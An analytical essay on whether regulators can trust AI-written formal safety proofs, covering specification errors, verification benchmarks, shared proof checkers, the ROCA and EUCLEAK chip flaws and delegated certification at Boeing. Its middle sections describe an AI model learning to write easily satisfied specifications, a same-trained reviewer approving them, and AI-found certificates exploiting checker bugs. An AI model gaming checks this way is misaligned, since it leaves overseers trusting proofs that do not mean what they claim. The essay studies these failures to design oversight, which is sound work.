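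The wrong formula is also easier to satisfy, so a developer who tries several translations and keeps the one that leads to a proof will tend to keep the mistake. Dalrymple and colleagues' plan for training AI translators carries a similar risk, though they don't identify it as one. They would count a translation as correct if an AI system proves it and it helps to prove other statements in the way the original does. The second condition is a sensible check in mathematics, where a theorem has many consequences, but a safety specification comes at the end of an argument, so there may be nothing further to compare.

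Benchmarks measure these abilities separately. In the 2025 vericoding benchmark, AI systems received more than 12,000 finished formal specifications and had to write programs with proofs. They succeeded on 82% of the problems in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a tool for Rust) and 27% in Lean. The scores measure only whether a program meets a specification somebody else supplied. Adding a plain-language description of each problem made little difference, which suggests that the systems could often satisfy a specification without being told its purpose.

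*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) shows how far proving has come since. Its system of AI agents, Aria (unrelated to the British agency), proved all 4,257 lemmas in four core modules of Iris, a framework for reasoning about programs that run at the same time. It took about 16 days without human help, and Coq checked every proof. But people had written the lemmas, and because Iris is public, the AI model may have seen the lemmas' existing proofs in training.

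AI systems did worse when they also had to write the specification. In VERINA, a 2025 benchmark of 189 programming tasks in Lean, the best AI model wrote specifications that were neither too weak nor too strict in about half the tasks, and it produced successful proofs in fewer than one in twenty. CLEVER, another 2025 benchmark, requires an AI system to prove that its specification is equivalent to a hidden one written by a person, and then to write a program that provably meets it. The first systems to try it completed one of its 161 problems. All of these scores predate today's AI models, which would probably score much higher.

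CLEVER comes closest to measuring whether a specification has the right meaning, because it tests whether the specification is equivalent to a trusted one, and a weak specification would fail. A regulator could rarely use this test, since it would need a trusted specification for the comparison, and if it had one, it would not need the AI system's version.

Even reference statements can be wrong. MiniF2F is a set of 488 competition problems that researchers had used for years to compare AI provers. Azim Ospanov and two colleagues reported in 2025 that the formal and plain-language versions differed for more than half of them. Earlier papers had reported success rates of 97% for translating problems and 69% for proving them, which together would suggest about 67% for doing both. When Ospanov and his colleagues required a proof of the original problem, the best result was about 36%. It rose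 to 70% after they corrected the problem set.

The error can also be in the human source. Paul Erdős stated a problem, now number 124 in an online collection, in three papers but left out a key condition in two of them. In late 2025, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle took only hours to prove the easier version created by the omission, as the mathematician Terence Tao explained. The proof was valid and the formal statement matched the text it came from. Similarly, an AI system could accurately translate a badly drafted statute into a formal specification that keeps the statute's errors.

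In a more recent case, OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and published a paper together with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its AI models may have found two different proofs. The mismatch may do no harm here, but it sets a bad precedent for regulation, because officials would read one argument while the computer checked another.

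Some tests give evidence about whether a specification captures what people intended. Google DeepMind spent four weeks on an AI-assisted verification of parts of Signal, a protocol for encrypted messages. According to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, DeepMind's system could not verify older versions of Signal with known flaws, and it identified the flaws correctly. A specification that rejects those versions rules out at least the known flaws. People gave input and reviewed the work at key stages, so the result is not a test of AI systems working alone.

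### What 722 manuscripts would mean for reviewers

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts in 372 families of related results, all from an unreleased AI model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model attempted about 4,000 problems, and that each result took, on average, as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, citing Scientific American, reports that nearly every result came from one AI agent answering one prompt.

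Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day (*OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two relied on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others. These quick, public corrections show some of the benefits of publication, but the episode also shows how an error spreads when an AI system builds on its own work.

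Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. If each family has one main result, people would have to check more than 200 line by line. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts close to his field. He found seven relevant, and only one had a formal proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Another mathematician said that reading the roughly 40-page list of summaries was overwhelming.

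A specialist who spent two weeks on each of the remaining 719 manuscripts would need about 29 years. Mathematicians can leave most of them unread, because nothing dangerous depends on an unchecked theorem in number theory. A regulator with an application to approve would have to read them or accept them unread. If the law made deployment depend on these reviews, every developer waiting for approval would also put pressure on the reviewers.

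Reviewers of a Lean proof need to study only the statement and the definitions behind it, but those definitions can be extensive. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes an 18-page OpenAI proof that became 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result that nobody had formalised. Most of those lines were presumably proof steps that a kernel could check alone, but reviewers can't tell which lines they need to read without working out what the main statement depends on.

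The manuscripts are also a selected sample. Andrew Sutherland of MIT thinks OpenAI should publish the problems its AI model failed to solve, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). An accreditor would also need to know about a developer's failed attempts. If a developer submitted one gate rule with a valid proof after its AI system had tried 4,000 translations of the law, the number of attempts would be a strong reason to examine the chosen translation closely.

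### One AI model in every role

Suppose a developer uses one AI model for all the safety work on the dam. The model reads a statute that mentions overtopping and writes a specification that leaves out the town. It then writes a world model that treats storm days as independent, and proves that the gate rule is safe. A fresh copy of the model reviews the documents and finds them complete, because it reads the statute the same way and has learned the same simple picture of rainfall. The proof checker provides the only independent check, and it does not test the assumptions in the specification or the world model.

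Training could make this worse without any deceit. If a developer rewards its AI model whenever a specification, world model and proof together win approval, the AI model may learn to write specifications that are easy to satisfy. If the reviewer was trained on the same rewards, it may learn to approve such specifications. Human engineers may also be tempted to write easy specifications, but a single AI model could repeat the same flaw across thousands of applications.

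ARIA decided to rely on commercial AI. A dedicated team with an £18 million grant might have produced a separately trained system for writing world models. Without such a system, the specifications, models and proofs are likely to come from the few companies whose own AI systems the law would regulate. Ammann lists the trustworthiness of these systems among the programme's open questions. Her approach assumes that AI agents can help a great deal without being trusted blindly, but she writes that how much they help still depends on how aligned and reliable they are.

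### Separate developers and short statements

An accreditor could require a different company's AI model for each role. This would remove the shared rewards and probably some shared habits, but the models would not be independent, because companies train them on much of the same text. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in 2025 and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

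Separation would also be hard to confirm without detailed records. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that an advisory group of mathematicians has asked AI companies to disclose the AI model, prompts and computing power behind each result. In October, OpenAI published estimates of the computing power and some summaries of the reasoning, but not the prompts or the AI model's name, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. An accreditor should require all of this, since a reviewer's AI model is not independent if its instructions came from the team that wrote the specification.

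The most practical safeguard is to have people read a short top-level statement. Ammann expects that as AI systems take over the proofs, people will mainly have to trust the specifications and assumptions, which they can then examine carefully. The dam's requirement fits on one line, but its symbols for the water level, the inflow patterns and the probability each depend on further definitions, and an error in any of those definitions can change what the line means.

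The audit therefore has to cover every definition. If the statement depends on 1,000 definitions and one is wrong, an auditor who samples 100 has a 10% chance of picking it. Reading all of them at 15 minutes each would take one person 250 hours, or a little over six weeks. That is practical for a dam, but much less so if the developer's AI system rewrites the definitions every week. An accreditor could reduce the work by approving a library of common definitions, as the French certification body does for Coq libraries, and asking for an audit only of new ones.

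### AI critics and withheld events

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could criticise specifications and search for cases where two candidates differ, as a solver could with specifications from two drafting teams. If one specification limits the yearly risk and the other the daily risk, the AI might produce a gate rule with a risk of 1 in 20,000 each day. This rule meets the daily limit, but its yearly risk is about 1.8% if the days are independent. An official shown this case would quickly see which limit the legislature meant.

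This use of AI seems safer than asking an AI system whether a specification is good. A person or a solver can confirm each case the critic finds, so the critic need not be trustworthy, and the accreditor can reward it for every real difference. The accreditor learns much less when the critic finds no difference, because both specifications may leave out the town. People who have not seen the AI system's version should therefore write at least one of the candidates.

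Testing a world model on events that its author has not seen works well when the author is a person. It is harder when the author is an AI system that has read much of the internet, including news reports and scientific papers about past floods. A fair test then needs unpublished records or events from after the AI system's training ended. At the dam, two years of recent data would be too little, as with the new river gauge. Twenty years of unpublished records would contain about 36 storm days, and the chance that a river with clustered storms would show no two storm days in a row would fall to about 3 in 10,000.

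The accreditor also has to guard against repeated attempts. If a bad world model has a 5% chance of passing a test, a developer that submits 20 different bad models has a 64% chance that at least one passes. Testing each model on new events would not help, because each attempt is another chance to pass by luck. The accreditor could allow only a few attempts or raise the standard with each one.

A successful test still gives no exact figure for the remaining error. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if a world model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each of n steps, a system that provably meets its specification in the model should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1 in 1,000, this lower bound is about 69% after a year of daily steps. To promise more, an accreditor would have to show that ε is much smaller, and there seems to be no reliable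 way to do this for a model of rare events.

### What an accreditor could check today

| Question | Evidence available now | What remains a matter of trust |
|---|---|---|
| Is the proof valid? | Two separate checkers accept the certificate, with only approved axioms | That no flaw lets one certificate fool both |
| Does the specification say what the law intends? | People read every definition, examine cases where versions differ, and replay known failures | That nobody has overlooked a kind of harm |
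| Does the world model fit the world? | Experts read it and test it on events its author could not have seen | That rare and future events will resemble the tested ones |
| Were the roles independent? | Records of the AI models, prompts and attempts behind each part | That the records are complete and the AI models do not share mistakes |
| Is the proof about the system in use? | The deployed software matches the version named in the certificate | That the hardware runs the software as the proof assumes |

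Ammann points out that a regulator needs good reason to believe that a proof is about the vendor's actual system.

On this evidence, an accreditor could accept AI-written components for something like the dam, where the statement is short, the records are good and a hydrologist can read the whole model. The approval should name the people who audited each part and make them answerable for it. OpenAI's staff accepted this kind of responsibility in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (August 2026), which states that an AI model generated the arguments but that the staff answer for the correctness of the manuscripts and the Lean proofs.

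An accreditor could not do the same for a world model of how people respond to a persuasive AI system. Regulators already lack the records needed to test such a model, and if an AI system wrote it, probably nobody could read all of it either.

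## How far would an error in one accredited component spread?

If a regulator accredits a component once on behalf of all developers, any error the auditors missed will be in every system that relies on it.

### A hundred systems and one checker

Suppose 100 AI systems each need a proof checker, and any checker has a 1% chance of a flaw serious enough to make the systems that rely on it fail. If each system has its own checker, and the flaws are independent, the chance that at least one system fails is

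$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

If all 100 systems share one checker instead of using separate ones, the chance of any failure falls to 1%, but a failure would then affect all 100. The expected number of failures is one in both cases.

| Arrangement | At least one system fails | All 100 fail | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate checker for each system | 63% | Practically never | 1 |
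| One checker for all | 1% | 1% | 1 |
| Two checkers for all, both of which must accept every proof | About 0.1% | About 0.1% | About 0.1 |

With separate checkers, the chance that five or more systems fail is about 0.3%. This matters because people cope with a few failures much better than with many at once. If one dam overflows, operators upstream can hold water back, and rescue crews can come from across the country. Neither would help much if 100 dams overflowed in the same week.

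If 100 developers share a component, they can also pool their testing budgets, which the first two rows leave out. If pooling cut the chance of a flaw from 1% to 0.1%, the expected number of failures would fall from one to 0.1. Sharing would then be the better choice unless losing 100 systems at once were more than ten times as bad as losing 100 at different times. For proof checkers, pooling seems right, since few developers could write a good checker or pay for the hostile testing it needs.

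### What a second checker buys

The last row of the table uses the beta-factor model, which reliability engineers apply to duplicated equipment. They split each component's chance of failure, q, into two parts. A share β comes from causes that hit both components at once, and the rest is independent. With q at 1% and β at 10%, the chance that both checkers are flawed is

$$\beta q + \left((1-\beta)q\right)^2 = 0.001 + 0.009^2 \approx 0.0011$$

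The chance that both checkers fail is about 1.1 in 1,000, compared with 1 in 10,000 if they were fully independent. A second checker therefore makes a failure about nine times less likely, rather than 100 times.

Nearly all the remaining risk is in the first term. In the simplest version of the model, where a common cause defeats every checker, adding a third checker lowers the total only from 1.08 to 1.00 in 1,000, while halving β lowers it to about 0.6. An accreditor should therefore pay to make two checkers more different, along the lines of aviation's guidance on dissimilar tools, before paying for a third.

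The formula counts the pair as failed whenever both checkers have a flaw, even if the flaws are unrelated. That is too pessimistic for honest developers, because two unrelated flaws would rarely let through the same certificate. It is about right for an AI system that searches for certificates. The false refutation of the Collatz conjecture, for example, got past two Lean kernels by using a different bug in each.

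The model's weak point is β, which nobody has measured for proof checkers. The 10% figure is only an illustration, and β could be much higher for a checker that copies code from another, as Lean4Lean did.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

The best-known evidence on shared mistakes comes from N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from one specification and a voter takes the majority answer. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates the proposal to 1978. If three versions each fail independently on one input in 10,000, at least two fail together on about 3 inputs in 100 million. If a tenth of each version's failures fall on inputs that defeat all three, the rate of joint failure is more than 300 times higher.

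Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions from the same specification without working together, and Knight and Leveson ran each one on a million tests. The individual programs were extremely reliable, but more than one failed on the same test substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. In a conclusion quoted by the embedded-systems engineer Jack Ganssle, Knight and Leveson reject independence with 99% confidence, though only for the problem in their experiment.

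Programmers working independently can overlook the same awkward case, such as three points that lie on one line, probably because some inputs are difficult for everyone.

The result annoyed some supporters of N-version programming. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about the work. The critics had a reasonable complaint if they meant that one experiment cannot settle the value of the method. But the experiment only had to show that nobody can assume the versions fail independently, and it did.

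NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that separately developed programs fail independently when the software must almost never fail, and that the subjective arguments for this assumption are too weak to make it an axiom. For example, if each of two checkers wrongly accepts one invalid certificate in 100,000 and their errors are independent, both will accept the same invalid certificate about once in 10 billion. Confirming with 95% confidence that the joint error rate is no higher than this would require running about 30 billion invalid certificates through both checkers without a single joint acceptance.

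*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991), a later study that included Knight, explains why engineers had expected more from software redundancy. Duplicating hardware works well because parts wear out at different times. Software does not wear out. It fails because of design mistakes, which a second copy of the design may share. According to a University of Washington lecture slide on the 1986 experiment, extra versions may bring an additive benefit but not a multiplicative one.

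That seems slightly too pessimistic for proof checkers, because in the Csmith tests no two unrelated compilers gave the same wrong answer. Disagreement between two checkers is also easier to handle than disagreement on an aircraft, where a voter must choose an answer even when the software versions disagree. A regulator can refuse a certificate if either checker rejects it, and the only drawback is delay.

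The Shape of Code attributes the revived interest in the method to language models, which make extra versions easy to produce. If an accreditor had one AI model write ten checkers, they would look different, but all ten could contain the model's mistakes about the logic, and β would be high.

### ROCA

Certified security chips show how such errors spread. In 2017 researchers revealed a flaw, known as ROCA, in a library that the German chipmaker Infineon supplied with its chips. The library generated keys for RSA, a widely used method of encryption and digital signature.

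An RSA key is safe only if nobody can work out the two large prime numbers that were multiplied to make it. Finding random primes is slow on a small chip, so the library built them to a pattern:

$$p = k \times M + (65537^a \bmod M)$$

M is a fixed public number, while k and a are secret. Nemec, Sys and colleagues (2017), in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, found that M is nearly as large as the prime itself, which limits how much the secret values can vary. For 512-bit keys, this cut the number of possible primes from about 2^256 to 2^99. An attacker needs only the public key to exploit this. *Security Advisory 2017-023* (2017), from the EU's computer security team, CERT-EU, estimates that breaking a 2048-bit key, the most common length at the time, would cost at most $40,300 in rented computing, and a 1024-bit key at most $76.

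The flaw had been in the library since 2012 at the latest and went unnoticed for about five years. During that time, devices containing the library passed evaluations under the Common Criteria, at level 5 of 7 with additions, and under FIPS 140-2, the American standard for cryptographic modules. Nemec and colleagues estimate that the flaw affected at least tens of millions of devices. In a random sample of about 130,000 Estonian identity-card keys, 55% were vulnerable. The researchers also tested 41 laptop models for weak security chips and found 10 vulnerable. Microsoft, Google, HP, Lenovo and Fujitsu all issued updates and guidance, according to *ROCA*, the disclosure page of CRoCS, the research group that found the flaw.

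One constant in Infineon's shared library weakened both national identity cards and laptops. Products with the same Infineon hardware were unaffected if their makers had written their own key generator. A similar published method for building primes on smart cards is also safe. The main difference seems to be that it picks a random value where Infineon always used 65,537.

Nemec and colleagues had no access to the library's code, so they worked backwards from odd statistics in keys exported from the cards. They blame secrecy for part of the delay, because the certification process gives credit to designs that attackers cannot easily obtain. They recommend that important systems generate keys with two or more independent implementations, so that one flawed library cannot ruin the key. This advice and their argument for publishing the code both apply directly to proof checkers.

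### EUCLEAK

Seven years later, another flaw turned up in Infineon's cryptographic software, this time in its version of ECDSA, a different digital signature method. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) describes how Roche used it to extract a secret key from a YubiKey, a small device that people plug in to prove their identity when they log in.

To sign a message, the chip picks a fresh secret number k and combines it with its permanent private key d. The signature consists of two numbers, r and s, and h is a digest of the message. Anyone who learns k for a single signature can calculate the permanent key:

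$$d = r^{-1}(ks - h) \bmod N$$

To sign, the chip has to calculate the inverse of a secret number, k. In Infineon's software, the time this took depended on the number being inverted. The software first multiplied k by a random number to disguise it, but the random number was too small to hide k. Roche held a probe above the chip, recorded its electromagnetic signals for a few minutes and recovered the key by computer about a day later.

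The vulnerable code had been in Infineon's chips for 14 years and had gone through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations, nearly all of which tested resistance to attack at the highest or second-highest level. Roche confirmed the attack on the YubiKey 5 series and on a smart card from the manufacturer Feitian, and found strong signs of the same weakness in two other Infineon chips. He suspects that every Infineon security chip that uses the company's own library is vulnerable, which could include some electronic passports, cryptocurrency wallets and cars, but he did not test those products. Infineon neither confirmed nor denied this, and developed a fix. Swissbit reported in *Security Advisory SB-2024-01* (2024) that its iShield Key 1 is also affected.

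heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that Germany's Federal Office for Information Security issued three new certificates for Infineon computer-security chips with updated software, and said that the German identity card was not vulnerable. It was still analysing other products. Owners of older YubiKeys cannot update them.

If each of the 80 evaluations had an independent 5% chance of finding the flaw, the chance that all of them would miss it is only 0.95^80, or about 1.7%. So either the flaw was very hard to find, or the evaluations were not independent. Roche needed two years of intermittent work to find it, which supports the first explanation, but he had no source code and the evaluators did. The second explanation probably matters more, because many of the evaluations covered new versions of the same chips, and evaluators who follow the same methods and rely on earlier results are likely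 to miss the same thing. The 80 evaluations were therefore weak evidence that the library was safe, and the number of times an accredited checker has passed review would be similarly weak evidence that it is sound.

The attack needs physical access, about €10,000 of equipment and considerable skill. Roche therefore advises people to keep using their keys, because logging in without one exposes them to the much greater danger of phishing. A regulator who discovered a flaw in a shared proof checker might face a similar choice if switching off all the systems that relied on it would do more harm than leaving them running for a week.

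### Which certificates rest on which

The Common Criteria scheme has no central list of which certified products depend on which others, so nobody could quickly say which ones a flaw like ROCA affected. A group at Masaryk University in Brno, which had also worked on ROCA, built *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023), a tool that matches certified products with publicly known vulnerabilities and records which certificates refer to each other.

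*Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024) maps 5,394 certified products and 2,712 references between them. Nearly 62% of smart cards reuse a component from another certified product or share one with it, compared with fewer than 3% of products unrelated to smart cards. In November 2023, 23% of all valid smart cards depended on at least one of ten certificates. The certificate with the most dependants covered an Infineon chip that came with the ROCA-vulnerable library, and 77 other products relied on it directly or indirectly.

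A reference does not prove that a flaw would spread, since a product may not use the faulty part of the component. The researchers read the documents behind 245 references to the most relied-on products in the smaller clusters. In 69% of those references, one product contained the whole of the other. They could not do this for the largest cluster, which has 707 products. The map also covers only certified products, so it understates the reach of a flawed chip used in uncertified devices.

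Reliance is concentrated on a few certificates because reusing one saves money. A smart-card maker that builds on a certified chip has to show only that it uses the chip correctly, and doesn't have to pay for another evaluation of the chip itself. The most relied-on certificates also tend to have higher assurance levels, although the correlation is weak. An accredited proof checker or inflow model would attract developers for the same reasons, and within a few years most safety proofs might rest on two or three components without anyone having planned it.

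Janovsky and colleagues had to train a classifier to infer from the wording of certification documents whether one product uses another, and it is wrong in roughly one case in ten. An AI regulator could avoid this by requiring every safety certificate to list its checker, specification, world model and libraries, with version numbers, in machine-readable form. The regulator could then see when many certificates were coming to depend on the same component, and would know whom to warn if that component had an error.

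### Errors in a checker, a specification and a world model

Errors in the three components of a safety proof would spread in different ways. An exploit for a flawed checker can be reused at almost no cost. Anyone with a certificate that proves False can add a few lines and derive the safety of any system, so one discovery would work for 100 dams as easily as for one. ROCA and EUCLEAK were much harder to exploit at scale, because ROCA's attackers would have had to pay again for each key and EUCLEAK's would have had to get hold of each device.

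A flawed checker does little harm to honest developers, because a valid proof remains valid whichever checker was used. A corrected checker can also distinguish good certificates from bad ones. Keys affected by ROCA, a flaw in RSA key generation, were similarly easy to identify, because anyone could test a key for the telltale pattern in microseconds.

A flawed specification misleads honest developers too. If the approved specification for dams omits the towns downstream, all 100 operators can prove that their gate rules comply and sincerely believe they are safe. Some would still choose a careful rule out of habit, but they would be at a competitive disadvantage, because an operator who is willing to open the gates fully can keep more water in the reservoir and sell more power. Careful operators would therefore tend to adopt the riskier rules as well.

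An error in a world model may stay hidden until conditions change. A model could describe a river well for decades and become wrong when the climate grows wetter, while every proof that relies on it still checks. How soon anyone notices depends on where the systems are. Suppose 100 dams share a model that wrongly treats storm days as independent, and each dam's true yearly chance of overflowing is 6%. If the dams are on separate rivers with unrelated weather, the chance that none overflows in a given year is 0.94^100, or 0.2%. The error would almost certainly come to light in the first year, after about six floods.

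If all 100 dams have the same weather, the chance of a quiet year is 94%, and the chance of ten quiet years in a row is 54%. Regulators might well approve more dams during that decade because of the good record. Then one storm would overwhelm them all. The error is therefore hardest to detect in the same case where it does the most damage.

Requiring each proof to hold in two world models would help if one of the modellers had allowed for clustered storms. But modellers who study the same river learn from the same records, so both could miss the clustering. Even Florida's six hurricane models have to reproduce losses from many of the same storms. A regulator could also limit how many dams in one river basin rely on a single inflow model, as banking rules limit how much a bank may lend to one borrower.

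## What has happened when certification was delegated to parties with a stake in the result?

Someone has to examine the inflow models and proof checkers that many developers will share, and the people who know most about them usually work for the companies that need approval. Governments have faced this problem with aircraft, bonds and security products, and have often let an interested party do the examination or pay for it.

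### How an overseer comes to serve its client

Suppose the dam regulator lets private assessors approve inflow models, and each operator pays its assessor. An assessor who refuses a model may lose a customer. If the operator can also choose its assessor, the result can be biased even when every assessor is honest. Four assessors might put the yearly risk of overtopping at 0.5, 0.9, 1.1 and 3 in 10,000. Their average of about 1.4 is above the legal limit of 1 in 10,000, but the operator needs only one approval, so it will hire the assessor who said 0.5. The economists Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp showed in a 2009 mathematical model of credit ratings that this bias grows as products become more complicated, because honest assessors then disagree more.

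The prospect of a job can have the same effect as a fee. Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia reported in 2016 that credit analysts who later went to work for a company they rated had given it inflated ratings before they left. Even an overseer who receives no money from the client may depend on its knowledge. If only the operator's engineers understand the inflow model, the regulator learns about its weaknesses from the people who want it approved.

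The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. In 2014, Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter test for regulatory capture, which requires showing that a policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry's deliberate efforts helped to cause the move. A bad decision isn't enough, because overseers also make honest mistakes.

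### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

US law lets the FAA delegate certification work to qualified people outside the agency. Under Organization Designation Authorization, which took full effect in 2009, the FAA designates a company, and some of the company's employees decide on the FAA's behalf whether its designs comply with the rules. The FAA remains responsible for the final certificate. It meant to delegate well-understood, low-risk work and keep new or safety-critical designs for its own engineers.

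Boeing had about 1,500 of these employees, known as authorized representatives, and it paid and supervised them. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the House Transportation Committee's Democratic staff after an 18-month investigation, reports that designees had previously dealt regularly with a named person at the FAA. Under the new scheme, Boeing managers and advisers stood between the representatives and the FAA's specialists. This saved the FAA time, but representatives had to raise their concerns through the company.

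The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers, only six of whom were senior. Boeing had more than 60 representatives for each FAA engineer in the office.

### The 737 MAX flight-control software

The 737 MAX was a 1960s aircraft updated with larger engines, which tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. In a 2013 meeting, Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to more certification work and pilot training. One of the authorized representatives agreed with the plan.

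The original MCAS worked only at high speed and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Within hours of approving the redesign, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign.

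In 2015, the FAA decided to review the stabiliser's safety analysis itself. Boeing submitted a revised version in November 2016, and the next month the FAA accepted it and passed the approval to Boeing's own representatives. Across the project, Boeing's share of the certification tasks rose from 28 of 87 in 2013 to 79 of 91 in November 2016. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017.

The safety analysis depended on how quickly pilots would react if MCAS switched on by mistake. FAA guidance allowed one second to notice a problem and three more to act, according to AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval*. Boeing tested the hazard in a simulator and rated it "major", the second-lowest of four categories. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, reports in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple*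 (2019) that these tests moved the stabiliser but did not simulate a faulty sensor. A faulty sensor would also have shaken the pilot's control column and set off airspeed and altitude warnings, so the simulator pilots had a much easier problem to diagnose.

Boeing had evidence that four seconds was too short. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond and judged the result "catastrophic". The committee found that four authorized representatives knew about this evidence. It found no sign that any of them had told the FAA, and no rule required them to.

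In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. The system pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019 after another false sensor reading, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

In a safety proof, the four-second figure would have been part of the world model, and the company could likewise have left the measurement that contradicted it in its files.

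### Error, pressure and compliance

AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) summarises an international panel's findings that the FAA's assumptions about pilot reaction times dated back decades and that pilots in real accidents may take much longer to react. Delegation did not create these assumptions, and an FAA engineer with no connection to Boeing might have accepted them too. Delegation did harm by keeping the 10-second result, and the full extent of the redesign, from people who could have questioned the assumed reaction times.

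The evidence of pressure on the representatives is more direct. In a November 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey doesn't show how many decisions the pressure changed. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that the international panel also found signs of undue pressure and too few FAA specialists on the project.

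Senior officials were also close to industry. The FAA expanded its delegation scheme after advice from a 2012 committee co-chaired by Ali Bahrami, an FAA manager, and a Boeing employee who worked on the company's delegation. Bahrami then spent several years at the Aerospace Industries Association, a trade body, and returned to the FAA in 2017 as its head of aviation safety. This shows how few people understand certification, but not that Bahrami made any decision improperly.

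The House committee blames regulatory capture. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG, 2021) was more restrained. It concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also found that the delegation scheme did not make Boeing's representatives independent enough. A draft FAA review after the first crash had found gaps in what Boeing told the agency, but no breach of the rules.

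JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the international panel's own report, concludes more generally that an aircraft can comply with every rule and still be unsafe, because complex systems interact in ways the rules do not cover. The same applies to a proof, which is a form of compliance. By Carpenter and Moss's test, the 2013 plan to play down MCAS is good evidence of an intent to avoid scrutiny. The reaction-time figure looks more like an old mistake that nobody had a reason to revisit.

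### What changed after the crashes

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020, and the House Transportation Committee (2021) urged the FAA to apply it without delay. The law requires the FAA to approve each representative a manufacturer picks, gives representatives FAA advisers they can contact directly, and makes it an offence to interfere with the representatives' work. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS. Before the FAA delegates decisions about a critical design feature, it must check the assumptions about how pilots will behave.

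These changes address the FAA's dependence on Boeing's knowledge, but Boeing still pays the representatives. Boeing had reorganised to protect them by the time an expert panel created by the same law reported in February 2024. The panel thought the reorganisation was an improvement, but found that managers could still retaliate through salaries and the ranking of staff for temporary lay-offs.

In January 2024 a panel covering an unused door came off a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted its bolts. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing about $3.1 million. It alleged, among other things, that an employee had pressed a representative to sign off an aircraft the representative had found noncompliant, so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. This suggests that the 2020 law made such pressure easier to punish but did not end it.

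The FAA nevertheless kept the scheme, renewing Boeing's authority for three years from June 2025. That September it also let Boeing resume issuing final airworthiness certificates for some new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, a power it had withdrawn in 2019 for the 737 MAX and in 2022 for the 787. Boeing and the FAA were to issue the certificates in alternate weeks so that inspectors could compare results. Two of the 14 recommendations in the inspector general's audit are still listed as open, including one to update the rule that determines when a changed aircraft has to meet newer safety standards.

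### Credit ratings with legal force

A credit rating is a private company's opinion about how likely a borrower is to repay. US regulators gave these opinions legal force. From 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission let brokers hold less capital against bonds with good ratings from agencies it recognised, chiefly Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch. A 2001 rule similarly tied banks' capital requirements to ratings. A bank needed about $4 of capital to hold $100 of ordinary home mortgages, but only $1.60 if the mortgages were bundled into a security that an agency rated triple-A. The law professor Frank Partnoy has argued that agencies were therefore selling regulatory licences as well as information.

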